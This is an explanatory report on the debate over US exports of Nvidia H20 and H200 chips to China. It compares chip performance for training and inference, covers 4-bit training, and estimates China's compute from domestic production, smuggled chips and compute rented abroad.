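Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia chips using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. ITIF points out that CUDA natively supports PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three popular toolkits for building models. Huawei's alternative, CANN, natively supports Huawei's own toolkit, MindSpore. Switching platforms takes time, and ITIF expects that developers who have switched once may not want to switch back. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). The stack is the chips, software and AI models that developers build on.

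Huang also worries about customers outside China. He says half of the world's AI developers are in China, and Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run. If those models ran best on Huawei chips, buyers in the Middle East or Africa would have a reason to choose Huawei. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei chips first.

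Patel doubted that developers are so firmly tied to one kind of chip. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese competitors still caught up. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of work and that older computing platforms such as x86 and ARM have proved hard to displace. Mowshowitz thinks the efficiency lost by switching is modest. Neither side quantified the work or the lost efficiency. Anthropic's example shows that a rich developer with skilled engineers can switch, but the small companies Huang has in mind, which want a downloaded model to work immediately, may not be able to.

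Sales would improve Chinese AI capability in the short run, since developers will stay with Nvidia only if its chips work well for them. The long-run effect on Chinese models is less clear. Huawei would have fewer developers improving its software, and Washington could still threaten to cut off the supply of Nvidia chips. But the threat would limit Chinese AI only if Washington were willing to carry it out.

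### Older chips and the frontier

Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Sacks called the H200 a "lagging" one. White House officials told Albergotti that approved Chinese buyers would stay about 18 months behind the state of the art. ITIF stresses that American companies already have Blackwell chips and will get the Rubin generation next. The 18 months refers to the age of the hardware, and the officials did not estimate the frontier lag.

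ITIF gives one comparison of computing capacity, in which China has about a quarter of the world's total and the United States has 44%. That American lead of less than two to one is far smaller than the fivefold lead in AI supercomputers that the Institute for Progress reported in October 2025. ITIF does not explain what it counts, but counting data centres of every kind, including those without AI chips, would account for much of the difference. ITIF also says that China has surplus computing capacity and that electricity is a bigger bottleneck than chips.

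The administration also relied on a comparison of whole systems. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) quotes a person familiar with the deliberations as saying that Trump approved the H200 after concluding that Huawei already sold systems of comparable performance. A December letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cites a report that officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses 384 chips, as good as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses 72. Huawei can therefore match one of Nvidia's best systems by using more than five times as many chips, but the comparison does not show that it can make enough chips for many such systems.

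According to Albergotti, officials also thought that the number of H200s would be "too low to matter" for competition with the large American cloud companies. That number could still be high enough to take business from Huawei, as hoped. Exports at the January cap would be small compared with what American customers were expected to add in 2026, but more than double CNAS's estimate of Chinese production.

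In the interview with Patel, Huang also argued that China already had enough compute for the capabilities that worry Washington. They were discussing Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Huang said it was trained on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, and that China has that kind of compute in abundance. If China needs more, he said, it can link larger numbers of older chips, because it has plenty of energy to run them.

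Patel replied that there is no single threshold. More compute lets a country train a better model and run more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. China's abundant energy also supports Patel's argument, because if China has powered data centres standing empty, chips are its constraint and it can use each imported one immediately. Huang put Huawei's shipments in the "millions" and American compute at 100 times that of anywhere else, but gave no source for either number. He also maintained that sales would not affect China's access to compute but would decide whether its developers stayed on CUDA. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that both claims could be true only if Huawei were able to replace every Nvidia chip that China did not get.

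### A few hundred thousand chips or several million

Four days after Trump's announcement, the Carnegie Endowment published *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025), which argues that the number of chips sold matters far more than which chip is sold. Millions of H200s could upend the competition, but a couple of hundred thousand would help the companies that bought them and leave the United States well ahead. Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, does not expect the sales to weaken Huawei much, because China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the chip controls and its government had signalled that foreign chips would only fill gaps in domestic supply.

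Citing the Institute for Progress, the essay warns that unlimited sales would cut the American advantage in "installed" compute from more than tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. The institute's ratios are actually for compute added in 2026, so the lead in installed compute would shrink less. On either measure, small sales would reduce the lead much less than large ones. In the institute's FP8 model, with elastic supply and no smuggling, 200,000 H200s would reduce the American advantage in compute added that year from 21-fold to about 16-fold, while 2 million would reduce it to fivefold.

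The ratio falls steadily as sales rise, with no threshold at which the chips suddenly become dangerous. Phillips-Robins separately argues for treating small shipments differently because many of the chips would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or rented in countries such as Malaysia. This replacement could be large, since the institute assumes smuggling in 2026 equivalent to about 700,000 H200s at FP8. However, a developer short of compute might buy the legal chips and continue to buy smuggled ones.

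The essay proposes using export licences to control the volume. The Commerce Department can specify how many chips a licence covers and when it expires, and it can revoke the licence at any time. It could also withhold each approval until Beijing made progress on something Washington wanted, such as rare-earth shipments. The administration had already moved slowly in the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump promised chip partnerships there totalling millions of processors, and six months later the department had approved 35,000.

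Washington had asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to accept economic losses for the sake of technology controls. Phillips-Robins argues that even small sales to China might lead them to question why they should. Their cooperation also matters to the plan to take Huawei's customers, which would work best alongside tighter limits on chipmaking machines. Phillips-Robins would first restrict lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML produces.

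### Fixing a ratio instead of a delay

The administration's idea of keeping China a set distance behind returns to an older policy. Before 2022, the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) write in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They accept the return to a relative lead but object to measuring it as "about 18 months behind" the best American chip, because every advance by Nvidia would then eventually improve what China can buy, even if Chinese chipmakers had made no progress. McGuire raised the same objection in December, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces. McGuire warned that an 18-month delay could open Blackwell sales in mid-2026, although no Chinese company planned to match the GB200 this decade. The January rule avoids this by setting fixed performance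 limits, which stay in place unless the administration changes them.

Lutnick had offered a different standard in July 2025, saying the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build", as Quartz reported. Phillips-Robins and Tan are stricter and would allow only chips that match the best ones China makes in commercial quantities. The H200 would fail that test, since it outperforms the 910C. The H20 is harder to classify because it has about a fifth of the 910C's processing power but 25% more memory bandwidth.

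To limit quantity, they propose a target ratio of total American compute to total Chinese compute. They put the current ratio between 9 and 12 and suggest letting it fall to about 8 or 9. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10. The committee had suggested a similar limit in an August 2025 letter, which proposed holding China's aggregate computing power to 10% of America's (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

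Neither proposal says how many chips these ratios would allow. Suppose that the United States has 10 million H200-equivalents and China has 1 million. Over the next year the American total doubles, which is less growth than the Institute for Progress forecast for 2026, and Chinese factories add 390,000, the CNAS estimate. Ignoring smuggling and worn-out chips, China could then import:

| Minimum US advantage | H200s allowed at the start | H200s allowed in total by the end of the year |
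|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 250,000 | 1,110,000 |
| 9 to 1 | 110,000 | 830,000 |
| 10 to 1 | 0 | 610,000 |

Although the starting totals are invented, a fixed ratio would let exports grow quickly whenever American compute does. By the end of the year, the targets of 8 and 9 would allow roughly as many chips as CNAS's estimate of the January cap, which Phillips-Robins and Tan consider too generous. They believe the cap could permit as many as 2 million sales. That would require 4 million sales in the United States, twice as many as the H200s CNAS thought Nvidia had sold worldwide. Sales of 2 million are therefore plausible only if Washington also licenses other chips.

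A ratio is also hard to enforce because nobody knows it precisely. Moolenaar's limit of 10 lies inside the estimated range of 9 to 12, so officials could not be sure whether sales were allowed. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the administration estimated Huawei's 2025 production capacity at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If all of those were 910Cs, the difference would be equivalent to about 460,000 H200s, more than half of what the 9-to-1 target allows in the table. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to estimate the ratio once a year, but Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that one error could then distort a year's orders, and the chips would stay in use for several years. They advise officials to decide whether selling too many chips or too few would be worse, and to set the ratio accordingly.

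In December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He did not say how many more, so even a ratio barely above one to one would satisfy the second condition.

### The factual questions in dispute

The two sides also disagree about what the United States should want, since opponents seek the largest possible lead and Phillips-Robins and Tan would accept a stable one. But much of the dispute turns on questions that evidence could answer:

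- **The worth of a chip.** Supporters rate the H200 by its distance from Nvidia's best product, and opponents by its advantage over Huawei's. The answer may differ between training and inference, especially for the H20.
- **The baseline.** Huang says that China already has plenty of chips. The estimates by CNAS and the Institute for Progress start from a Chinese industry that makes the equivalent of a few hundred thousand H200s a year.
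- **Additionality.** An imported chip adds its full power to the Chinese total only if it does not replace a Huawei chip, a smuggled chip or rented compute abroad. The hope of weakening Huawei depends on replacement, while the largest estimates of China's gain assume that there is none.
- **The quantity delivered.** Forecasts range from a couple of hundred thousand chips to more than 5 million, and both governments can reduce the number that arrives.
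- **The conversion into months.** Huang believes that China has passed the threshold that matters, whereas Patel expects every addition to help. To decide between them, one would need to know how much sooner a Chinese developer with more compute could match a given American model.

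## How much an H20 or H200 is worth for training and for running models

The H20 has most of the H200's memory bandwidth but only about a sixth of its processing power, so its value depends heavily on the task. Processing power limits training and the first stage of inference, *prefill*, in which the chip processes the whole prompt at once. Bandwidth matters most in the second stage, *decode*, in which the chip generates the answer one *token* (word fragment) at a time.

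### One model on two chips

Take a model with 70 billion weights, each occupying one byte. To process a token, a chip performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion in all. A prompt of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 1.4 quadrillion operations. To write a token for a single user, the chip must also fetch all 70 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. At their full rated speeds, the two chips perform as follows:

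| Job | H20 | H200 | H20 speed relative to H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 10,000-token prompt | 4.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 15% |
| Writing a 1,000-token answer for one user | 17.5 seconds | 14.6 seconds | 83% |
| Writing for as many users as possible | 2,100 tokens per second | 14,100 tokens per second | 15% |

The last row differs from the second because a chip can write a token for every waiting user each time it fetches the model's weights. Adding users barely slows the chip until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching, which happens at about 37 users on the H20 and about 206 on the H200. An H20 is therefore nearly as good as an H200 when serving few users, but much worse when serving many. The calculation leaves out the stored text of each conversation, which the chip also has to fetch. Long conversations add to this memory traffic, which makes the H20 compare better with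 the H200.

### The H20 as an inference chip

In *The H20 Problem* (April 2025), IFP argued that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, although the United States had banned the H100 from China and still allowed the H20. The H20's bandwidth advantage is about the same size, at 4.0 TB/s against about 3.4 for the H100 (calculated from the H200 having 40% more bandwidth than the H100). *Ban the H20*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, also gives the H20 a 20% advantage in peak tokens per second, along with 25% less delay between tokens, but only with few simultaneous users. With many users, the H100's greater processing power would put it ahead.

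IFP argued more broadly that inference had become part of developing models. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model uses inference to generate many attempts at a problem and then learns from the successful ones. Reasoning models also write thousands of tokens before they answer a user. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND similarly said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded in August 2025, that reasoning models had made the H20 more useful since its release, though he did not consider it a great training chip.

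The Institute for Progress puts the H20's price at $11,500, and Chinese buyers reportedly agreed to pay about $27,000 for an H200. At those prices, a dollar spent on H20s buys nearly twice as much memory bandwidth as a dollar spent on H200s, but only 35% as much processing power.

Anton Leicht argued in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that export controls were meant only to hinder frontier development, and that the H20 by itself does not let anyone develop a frontier model. He called it a top-tier chip for inference and conceded that the line between inference and training had blurred. The H20 can also do some training, and according to IFP, Tencent may have used H20s to train its model Hunyuan-Large. That would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to comply with American limits on supercomputers. Training on H20s is slow, and it takes nearly seven of them to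 match the rated speed of one H200.

The two methods differ even more, by a factor of about ten, when the H20 is compared with Huawei's Ascend 910C. By processing speed, one 910C is worth about five H20s. But IFP reports that the 910C reaches about 60% of the H100's performance at inference, and if the H20 reaches 120%, one H20 is worth two 910Cs for inference.

### Why an H200 training cluster costs about 50% more

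For training, the Institute for Progress compared the cost of two clusters with equal FP8 processing power, one built from B300s and one from H200s. Both use eight-chip servers. A B300 server performs 36 quadrillion operations per second (36 petaFLOP/s), rents for $41.24 an hour and draws up to 15.1 kilowatts. An H200 server reaches 16 petaFLOP/s, rents for $22.58 an hour and draws 10.2 kilowatts. Replacing one B300 server therefore takes 2.25 H200 servers (36 ÷ 16).

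The institute takes the rental prices as a guide to what the servers cost to buy. It assumes that networking costs rise in proportion to the number of chips. From Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters, it takes the shares of total cost that go to servers, networking and energy. The H200 cluster's cost follows from these figures:

| Item | Share of B300 cluster cost | H200 cost relative to B300 | Contribution |
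|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24 = 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Networking | 19% | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Energy | 10% | 2.25 × 10.2 ÷ 15.1 = 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.45 |

The total of 1.45 means that the H200 cluster costs 45% more than the B300 cluster, which the institute gives as "around 50%". Networking makes up a fifth of the B300 cluster's cost but more than half of the extra cost, because the H200 cluster has to connect 2.25 times as many chips. The estimate is therefore sensitive to the networking assumption.

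Newer prices suggest a similar or smaller premium. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the July 2026 cost to a large cloud company of owning and running a chip at $1.22 an hour for an H200 and $2.26 for a B300. If those figures already include networking and power, as a total cost of ownership normally does, the premium is 21%. If they cover the servers alone, it is 44%. A Chinese buyer might pay a higher premium, about 67% by the institute's method, if Nvidia passed on the whole 25% American charge and the charge applied to the full price of the server.

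The comparison also assumes that training does not need the newest way of connecting chips. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, such as the GB200 and GB300 NVL72, with every chip joined to every other by a fast connection called NVLink, while an H200 server joins only eight. In tests by the cloud company Nebius, a GB300 rack trained a 20-billion-weight language model 11% faster than the same number of B300s in eight-chip servers, and an image model 18% faster. These results suggest the institute's assumption holds fairly well, at least for small models. Industry experts told the institute that a penalty might appear in clusters of well over 100,000 chips.

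A dollar premium measures the handicap of a buyer who can get as many H200s as it wants. Under the January cap, Chinese companies cannot make up for the H200's lower performance by buying 2.25 times as many chips, whatever they are willing to pay. The important number for them is the H200's FP8 performance relative to a B300, which is about 0.44.

### From a 30-fold advantage to 1.7

Nvidia advertised a much larger gap for inference, claiming that the GB200 has 30 times the H200's performance per chip. The Institute for Progress divided that figure by three factors.

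It first divided by 2 to adjust for number format, because Nvidia had tested the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8. The GB200 performs 10,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 and 5,000 trillion in FP8.

It then divided by 3.5 for networking. The benchmark used a large *mixture-of-experts* model, which consists of many subnetworks and sends each token to only a few of them. When the subnetworks sit on different chips, the chips must exchange data constantly, and H200s slow down once the model spreads beyond one eight-chip server. Nvidia's results showed three drops in speed as the number of chips grew, from 24 to 17 tokens per second, from 11.5 to 8.5 and from 5.5 to 3. Together they leave 29% of the original speed:

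(17 ÷ 24) × (8.5 ÷ 11.5) × (3 ÷ 5.5) = 0.29, a loss of 3.5 times.

The last factor, 2.5, accounts for price, because a buyer can make up for the lower performance of cheaper chips by buying more of them. Dividing 30 by the product of the three factors, 17.5, leaves an advantage of 1.7 times. The institute found support in another Nvidia benchmark, in which a B200 running at FP8 without a large NVLink group was 4.3 times as fast as an H200, or 1.7 times after the same price adjustment.

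Two of these factors are open to doubt. Removing the networking loss requires H200s that work in large NVLink groups. Nvidia once marketed its older NVLink switch for groups of up to 256 Hopper chips but now supports only eight, and the institute speculates that Nvidia disabled the feature in software. A Chinese company would have to restore the feature without Nvidia's help. As a precedent, the institute cites Google, which joined two eight-chip A100 systems into one group of 16 in 2020.

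The price factor of 2.5 also looks high. In the institute's own rental figures, a B200 server costs 1.57 times as much as an H200 server. Dividing by 1.57 instead would leave Blackwell with a 2.7-fold advantage in both the main calculation and the cross-check.

The institute does not apply the 1.7-fold penalty to every job. At a slow four tokens per second, Nvidia's own 30-fold advantage shrinks to fivefold, and the other two factors reduce that to parity. For large mixture-of-experts models running at normal commercial speeds on H200s in ordinary eight-chip groups, industry experts told the institute that the penalty is 2.5- to 5-fold. This unfavourable case is common in China. DeepSeek R1 is a large mixture-of-experts model, and so are the GLM, Kimi and Qwen models that Nvidia compared with its own Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026.

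### What the tests found

SemiAnalysis has since run DeepSeek R1 on both generations. Its benchmark measures the cost of a million tokens at a given speed per user, because serving each user faster means serving fewer users at a time. Each figure in the table is the H200's cost divided by the Blackwell system's, so 2 means that the H200 costs twice as much. Long prompts have about 8,000 tokens and short ones about 1,000, and answers to both have about 1,000. The H200 ran in FP8 throughout.

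| Blackwell system | Format and prompt | Tokens per second per user | H200 cost ÷ Blackwell cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, eight-chip server | FP8, long | 50; 89; 128 | 2.0; 1.5; 0.86 |
| GB200, 72-chip rack | FP8, long | 65; 99; 133 | 3.7; 4.2; 3.3 |
| GB300, 72-chip rack | FP8, long | 57; 94 | 3.5; 3.8 |
| GB200, 72-chip rack | FP8, short | 59; 98; 136 | 7.8; 10.5; 8.2 |
| GB300, 72-chip rack | FP8, short | 98; 136 | 8.0; 8.1 |
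| GB200, 72-chip rack | FP4, long | 93 | 9.7 |
| GB300, 72-chip rack | FP4, long | 93 | 8.5 |

Some results for eight-chip servers are above 1.7 and others are below it. At the highest speed, each server has few users and bandwidth is the limit. The B300 then produces 1.6 times as many tokens per chip as the H200, about the same as the ratio of their bandwidths. That isn't enough to make up for the B300's higher price, so the H200 is cheaper per token. At the lowest speed, the B300 produces 3.7 times as many, which is more than its advantage in either bandwidth or FP8 processing power. Memory capacity probably explains the difference. DeepSeek R1's weights take up about 0.67 terabytes. An H200 server has 1.1 terabytes of memory and a B300 server has 2.3, so the B300 server has between three and four times as much room left for users' conversations.

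When prompts are long, the penalty is 3.3 to 4.2 against GB200 racks and 3.5 to 3.8 against GB300 racks, well within the institute's range of 2.5 to 5. When prompts are short, the penalty is about twice as large, because the chips spend more of their time generating text, the stage at which a mixture-of-experts model benefits most from the rack's fast connections. The institute's range is therefore too low for services that give long answers to short questions.

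The rack results may overstate Blackwell's advantage. Some systems assign prompt reading and answer writing to separate groups of chips, and SemiAnalysis warns that it then calculates the cost per chip in one group, so a direct comparison with ordinary servers is unfair. The FP4 results also compare 4-bit Blackwells with 8-bit H200s. An H200 can store weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which halves the weight data it has to fetch, so its real disadvantage is probably smaller than a factor of 8.5 or 9.7.

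The advertised gap between Hopper and newer chips has grown. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Nvidia used SemiAnalysis data to claim up to 35 times lower cost per token than Hopper for fast interactive services such as coding assistants. A summary on the forum SemiWiki of SemiAnalysis's own article, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), gives a range of 9.7 to 65 times, depending on speed. The lower end agrees with the FP4 results in the table. Few buyers would choose an H200 for the conditions at the upper end.

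These penalties compare the H200 with machines that Chinese companies are not allowed to buy. The Institute for Progress estimates that an H200 gives 16% more processing power and 32% more bandwidth per dollar than the 910C. That estimate is based on specifications, and the 910C performs worse in practice than its specifications suggest. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performs 60% as well as an H100, while its specifications imply 76%.

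### Whether 4-bit training changes the comparison

If developers could train entirely in FP4, a B300 server would reach 108 petaFLOP/s, and replacing it would take 6.75 H200 servers. By the same cost method, the H200 cluster would then cost about 340% more than the B300 cluster, compared with 45% more in FP8. The Institute for Progress considered FP4 training unlikely to matter soon. In December 2025 it knew of no flagship model trained in FP4, and earlier number formats had taken three to four years to spread. Google and Anthropic also used chips that do not support 4-bit training.

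The difficulty with 4-bit numbers is their low precision, since each can take only 16 values. Nvidia's NVFP4 format compensates by giving each block of 16 numbers its own scale. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), published in December, reported stable training in NVFP4 on up to 25 trillion tokens. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), published in June, described a much larger model trained in the same format on 20 trillion tokens. It has 550 billion weights, of which 55 billion are active for each token.

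To test how much the low precision had hurt the model, Nvidia went back to three points in the Ultra run and continued training from each in 16-bit numbers for another 74 billion tokens. The *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, differed by less than 0.4% on average. This is an indirect test, since Nvidia did not train a second model in 16 bits from the start, and Nvidia has an interest in the result. But it published the weights and the training recipe, and the run shows that 4-bit training works at a far larger scale than the 12-billion-weight experiment that the institute had as evidence.

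The Ultra run was still smaller than a frontier run. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, it took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a fifteenth of 10²⁶, which would occupy 100,000 H200s for six days at full speed. Results also vary with the 4-bit method used. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), an 8-billion-weight model had a final loss 0.87% above the 16-bit version's with the best of nine methods and 6.5% above it with the worst. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares training recipes on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

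Even a successful 4-bit run is less than three times as fast, because some of the work stays in higher precision. Nvidia kept the last 15% of Ultra's layers and several other parts above 4 bits. If those layers account for 15% of the arithmetic and run in FP8, a B300 finishes at most 2.3 times as fast as it would entirely in FP8. If they run in 16 bits, at half the FP8 speed, the limit is 1.7 times. Measured gains are smaller still for small models. The cloud company Lambda found in *MLPerf Training v5.1* that FP4 was only 13% faster than FP8 for training an 8-billion-weight model on eight B200s.

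NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* points to a larger gain. In June 2026, GB300 racks trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 racks of the same size. The two have the same FP8 speed, but the GB300 is 50% faster in FP4, so 4-bit arithmetic probably explains much of the difference. The H200 cluster's cost rises in proportion to whatever gain Blackwell owners achieve:

| Speed gain from FP4 on a B300 | Cost of an equal H200 cluster, relative to B300 |
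|---|---|
| None | 1.45 |
| 1.13 times (Lambda's result on B200s) | 1.6 |
| 1.7 times (upper limit, rest in 16 bits) | 2.5 |
| 2.3 times (upper limit, rest in FP8) | 3.4 |
| 3 times (everything in FP4) | 4.4 |

The premium would therefore be between the institute's 50% and about 240% for a developer who copies Nvidia's recipe. The 50% figure is still right for a developer who trains in FP8, but it becomes too low as 4-bit training spreads. The institute's alternative estimate, that an H200 cluster has 20% of the B300 cluster's performance per dollar, overstates the change.

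The institute's other argument for the H200 was that, as of December 2025, no published model was known to have been trained on Blackwell chips and most recent frontier models had been trained on Hoppers. That argument has become outdated faster. By June 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, Midjourney had trained version 8 of its image generator on a Blackwell cluster, and Cohere was training on GB200 racks. Thinking Machines Lab reported training and serving models twice as fast on GB300s as on the previous generation, a slightly smaller gain than the FP8 specifications imply. These examples show that training has moved to Blackwell, but not how much frontier models depend on it, because these developers are smaller than the American companies with the strongest models. A Hopper cluster can still run the same training job, but it needs more chips or more time.

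### Why a B300 is worth 2.3 or 3.8 H200s

These differences explain why sources convert the same chips at different rates. The 2.3 figure (2.5 for the faster version of the B300) compares FP8 speeds. The 3.8 figure (60,000 ÷ 15,832) compares ratings in TPP, the measure used in the export rules.

The TPP ratio is higher because the B300's rating is based on FP4. The chip performs three times as many operations in FP4 as in FP8, but TPP gives each FP4 operation half the weight, so the rating is 50% higher than it would be in FP8. The Institute for Progress warns that TPP can mislead when comparing chips across generations because it treats 4-bit and 8-bit operations as interchangeable. The 50% gain lies between Lambda's 13% and the upper limits for Nvidia's recipe, so a ratio of 3.8 is reasonable for a developer who trains partly in FP4. It overstates the B300 by 50% for a developer who uses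 only FP8.

The next table gives the worth of each chip in H200s.

| Measure | H20 | Ascend 910C | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (or other 8-bit) speed | 0.15 | 0.76 | 2.3–2.5 |
| TPP | 0.15 | 0.76 | 3.4–3.8 |
| Fastest format each chip supports | 0.15 | 0.76 | 6.8–7.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| Tokens per chip, DeepSeek R1 on eight-chip servers | – | – | 1.6–3.7 |

The choice of measure matters most for the B300 and the H20. A forecast of a million H200s comes to about 430,000 B300-equivalents if one B300 counts as 2.3 H200s, but about 260,000 if it counts as 3.8. Totals in H100-equivalents leave out memory, and ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* cautions that a single total for China's compute is incomplete. A million H20s and 150,000 H200s count the same in that unit, but the H20s have 5.6 times as much total memory bandwidth. Heim mentioned a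 rumoured successor, the H20E, whose newer memory would raise bandwidth to 5 TB/s or more at the same processing speed, leaving its value in H100-equivalents unchanged.

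## How much compute China has without the sales, and whether exports add to it

CNAS expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so exports at the January cap would have brought China's supply for the year to 3.3 times that output. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Huawei's output for the year at 880,000 H100-equivalents (an H200 counts as one). On that baseline, the same exports would only double the supply. Both results assume that the imports wouldn't replace any of China's other computing power. The imports would add less if they replaced Huawei chips, smuggled chips or computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

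### The stock at the end of 2025

Two analysts used different methods for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in two parts in 2026, and compared results only when both had finished. Each arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Aqib Zakaria counted the chips:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
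| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most certain, because the sellers are public companies. These imports include almost 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the total for Chinese-made chips, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, was a distant second with about 70,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria estimated rented compute by combining ranges for known clusters and then allowing for unreported ones. The most important known cluster is one that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

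More than a third of the total is therefore outside China, and the chips inside the country come to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) leads to almost the same result with a different mix, estimating 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and implying about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production. The two results agree partly because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei sales figures from Epoch. A more independent figure comes from a Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of the ChinaTalk article, that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the government counts 16-bit operations, but half as many if it counts 8-bit ones.

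The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so China had about 9% of the total inside its borders, or 14% including rented compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies a lower share, just over 5%, because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, puts about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By that figure, Colossus 2 alone would have more processing power than all the Chinese-made chips in Zakaria's count.

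### The estimate from demand

Nick Corvino, another ChinaTalk analyst, estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generation, surveillance and other inference in China would keep 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Business customers account for about 50,000 of these, assuming that Chinese companies use 40% as much as American ones. Chips that serve users stand idle at night and between requests, so Corvino assumed they work 55% of the time. Corvino estimated that training needs another 128,000 H100-equivalents, scaling up from the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model after adding 50% for suspected under-reporting.

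The last step assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use, with the rest in transit, under installation or in reserve:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000; 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

Corvino based the 20% on conversations and on the range others propose, and acknowledges that the stock estimate depends heavily on it. The stock would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 already include inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that run for only four months a year. The number in use averages 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). If those 271,000 chips are 20% of the fleet, the fleet is 1.4 million, half the published figure.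 A fleet of 2.8 million would require about 90% of the chips to be idle at any given moment.

So much idle hardware is hard to reconcile with the shortage that Chinese developers describe. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a 2026 tour of several leading Chinese AI companies, concludes that a lack of compute was holding them back. Corvino may have missed a lot of demand, or many of the chips may be hard to use. In either case, the match between the two totals adds little support to Zakaria's count. Zakaria's count is still the better guide, because readers can check each part of it against sales, court cases or known data centres.

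### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts from public allegations that people diverted chips to China in 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, appeared to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch discounted the allegations for possible errors and assumed that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

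The other estimate starts from the Chinese grey market, where reporters had found dozens of sellers. Epoch multiplied the probable number of sellers by the volume each handles, then added chips that buyers import without a middleman, which gave a median of 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch thinks could be from 10% to 80%.

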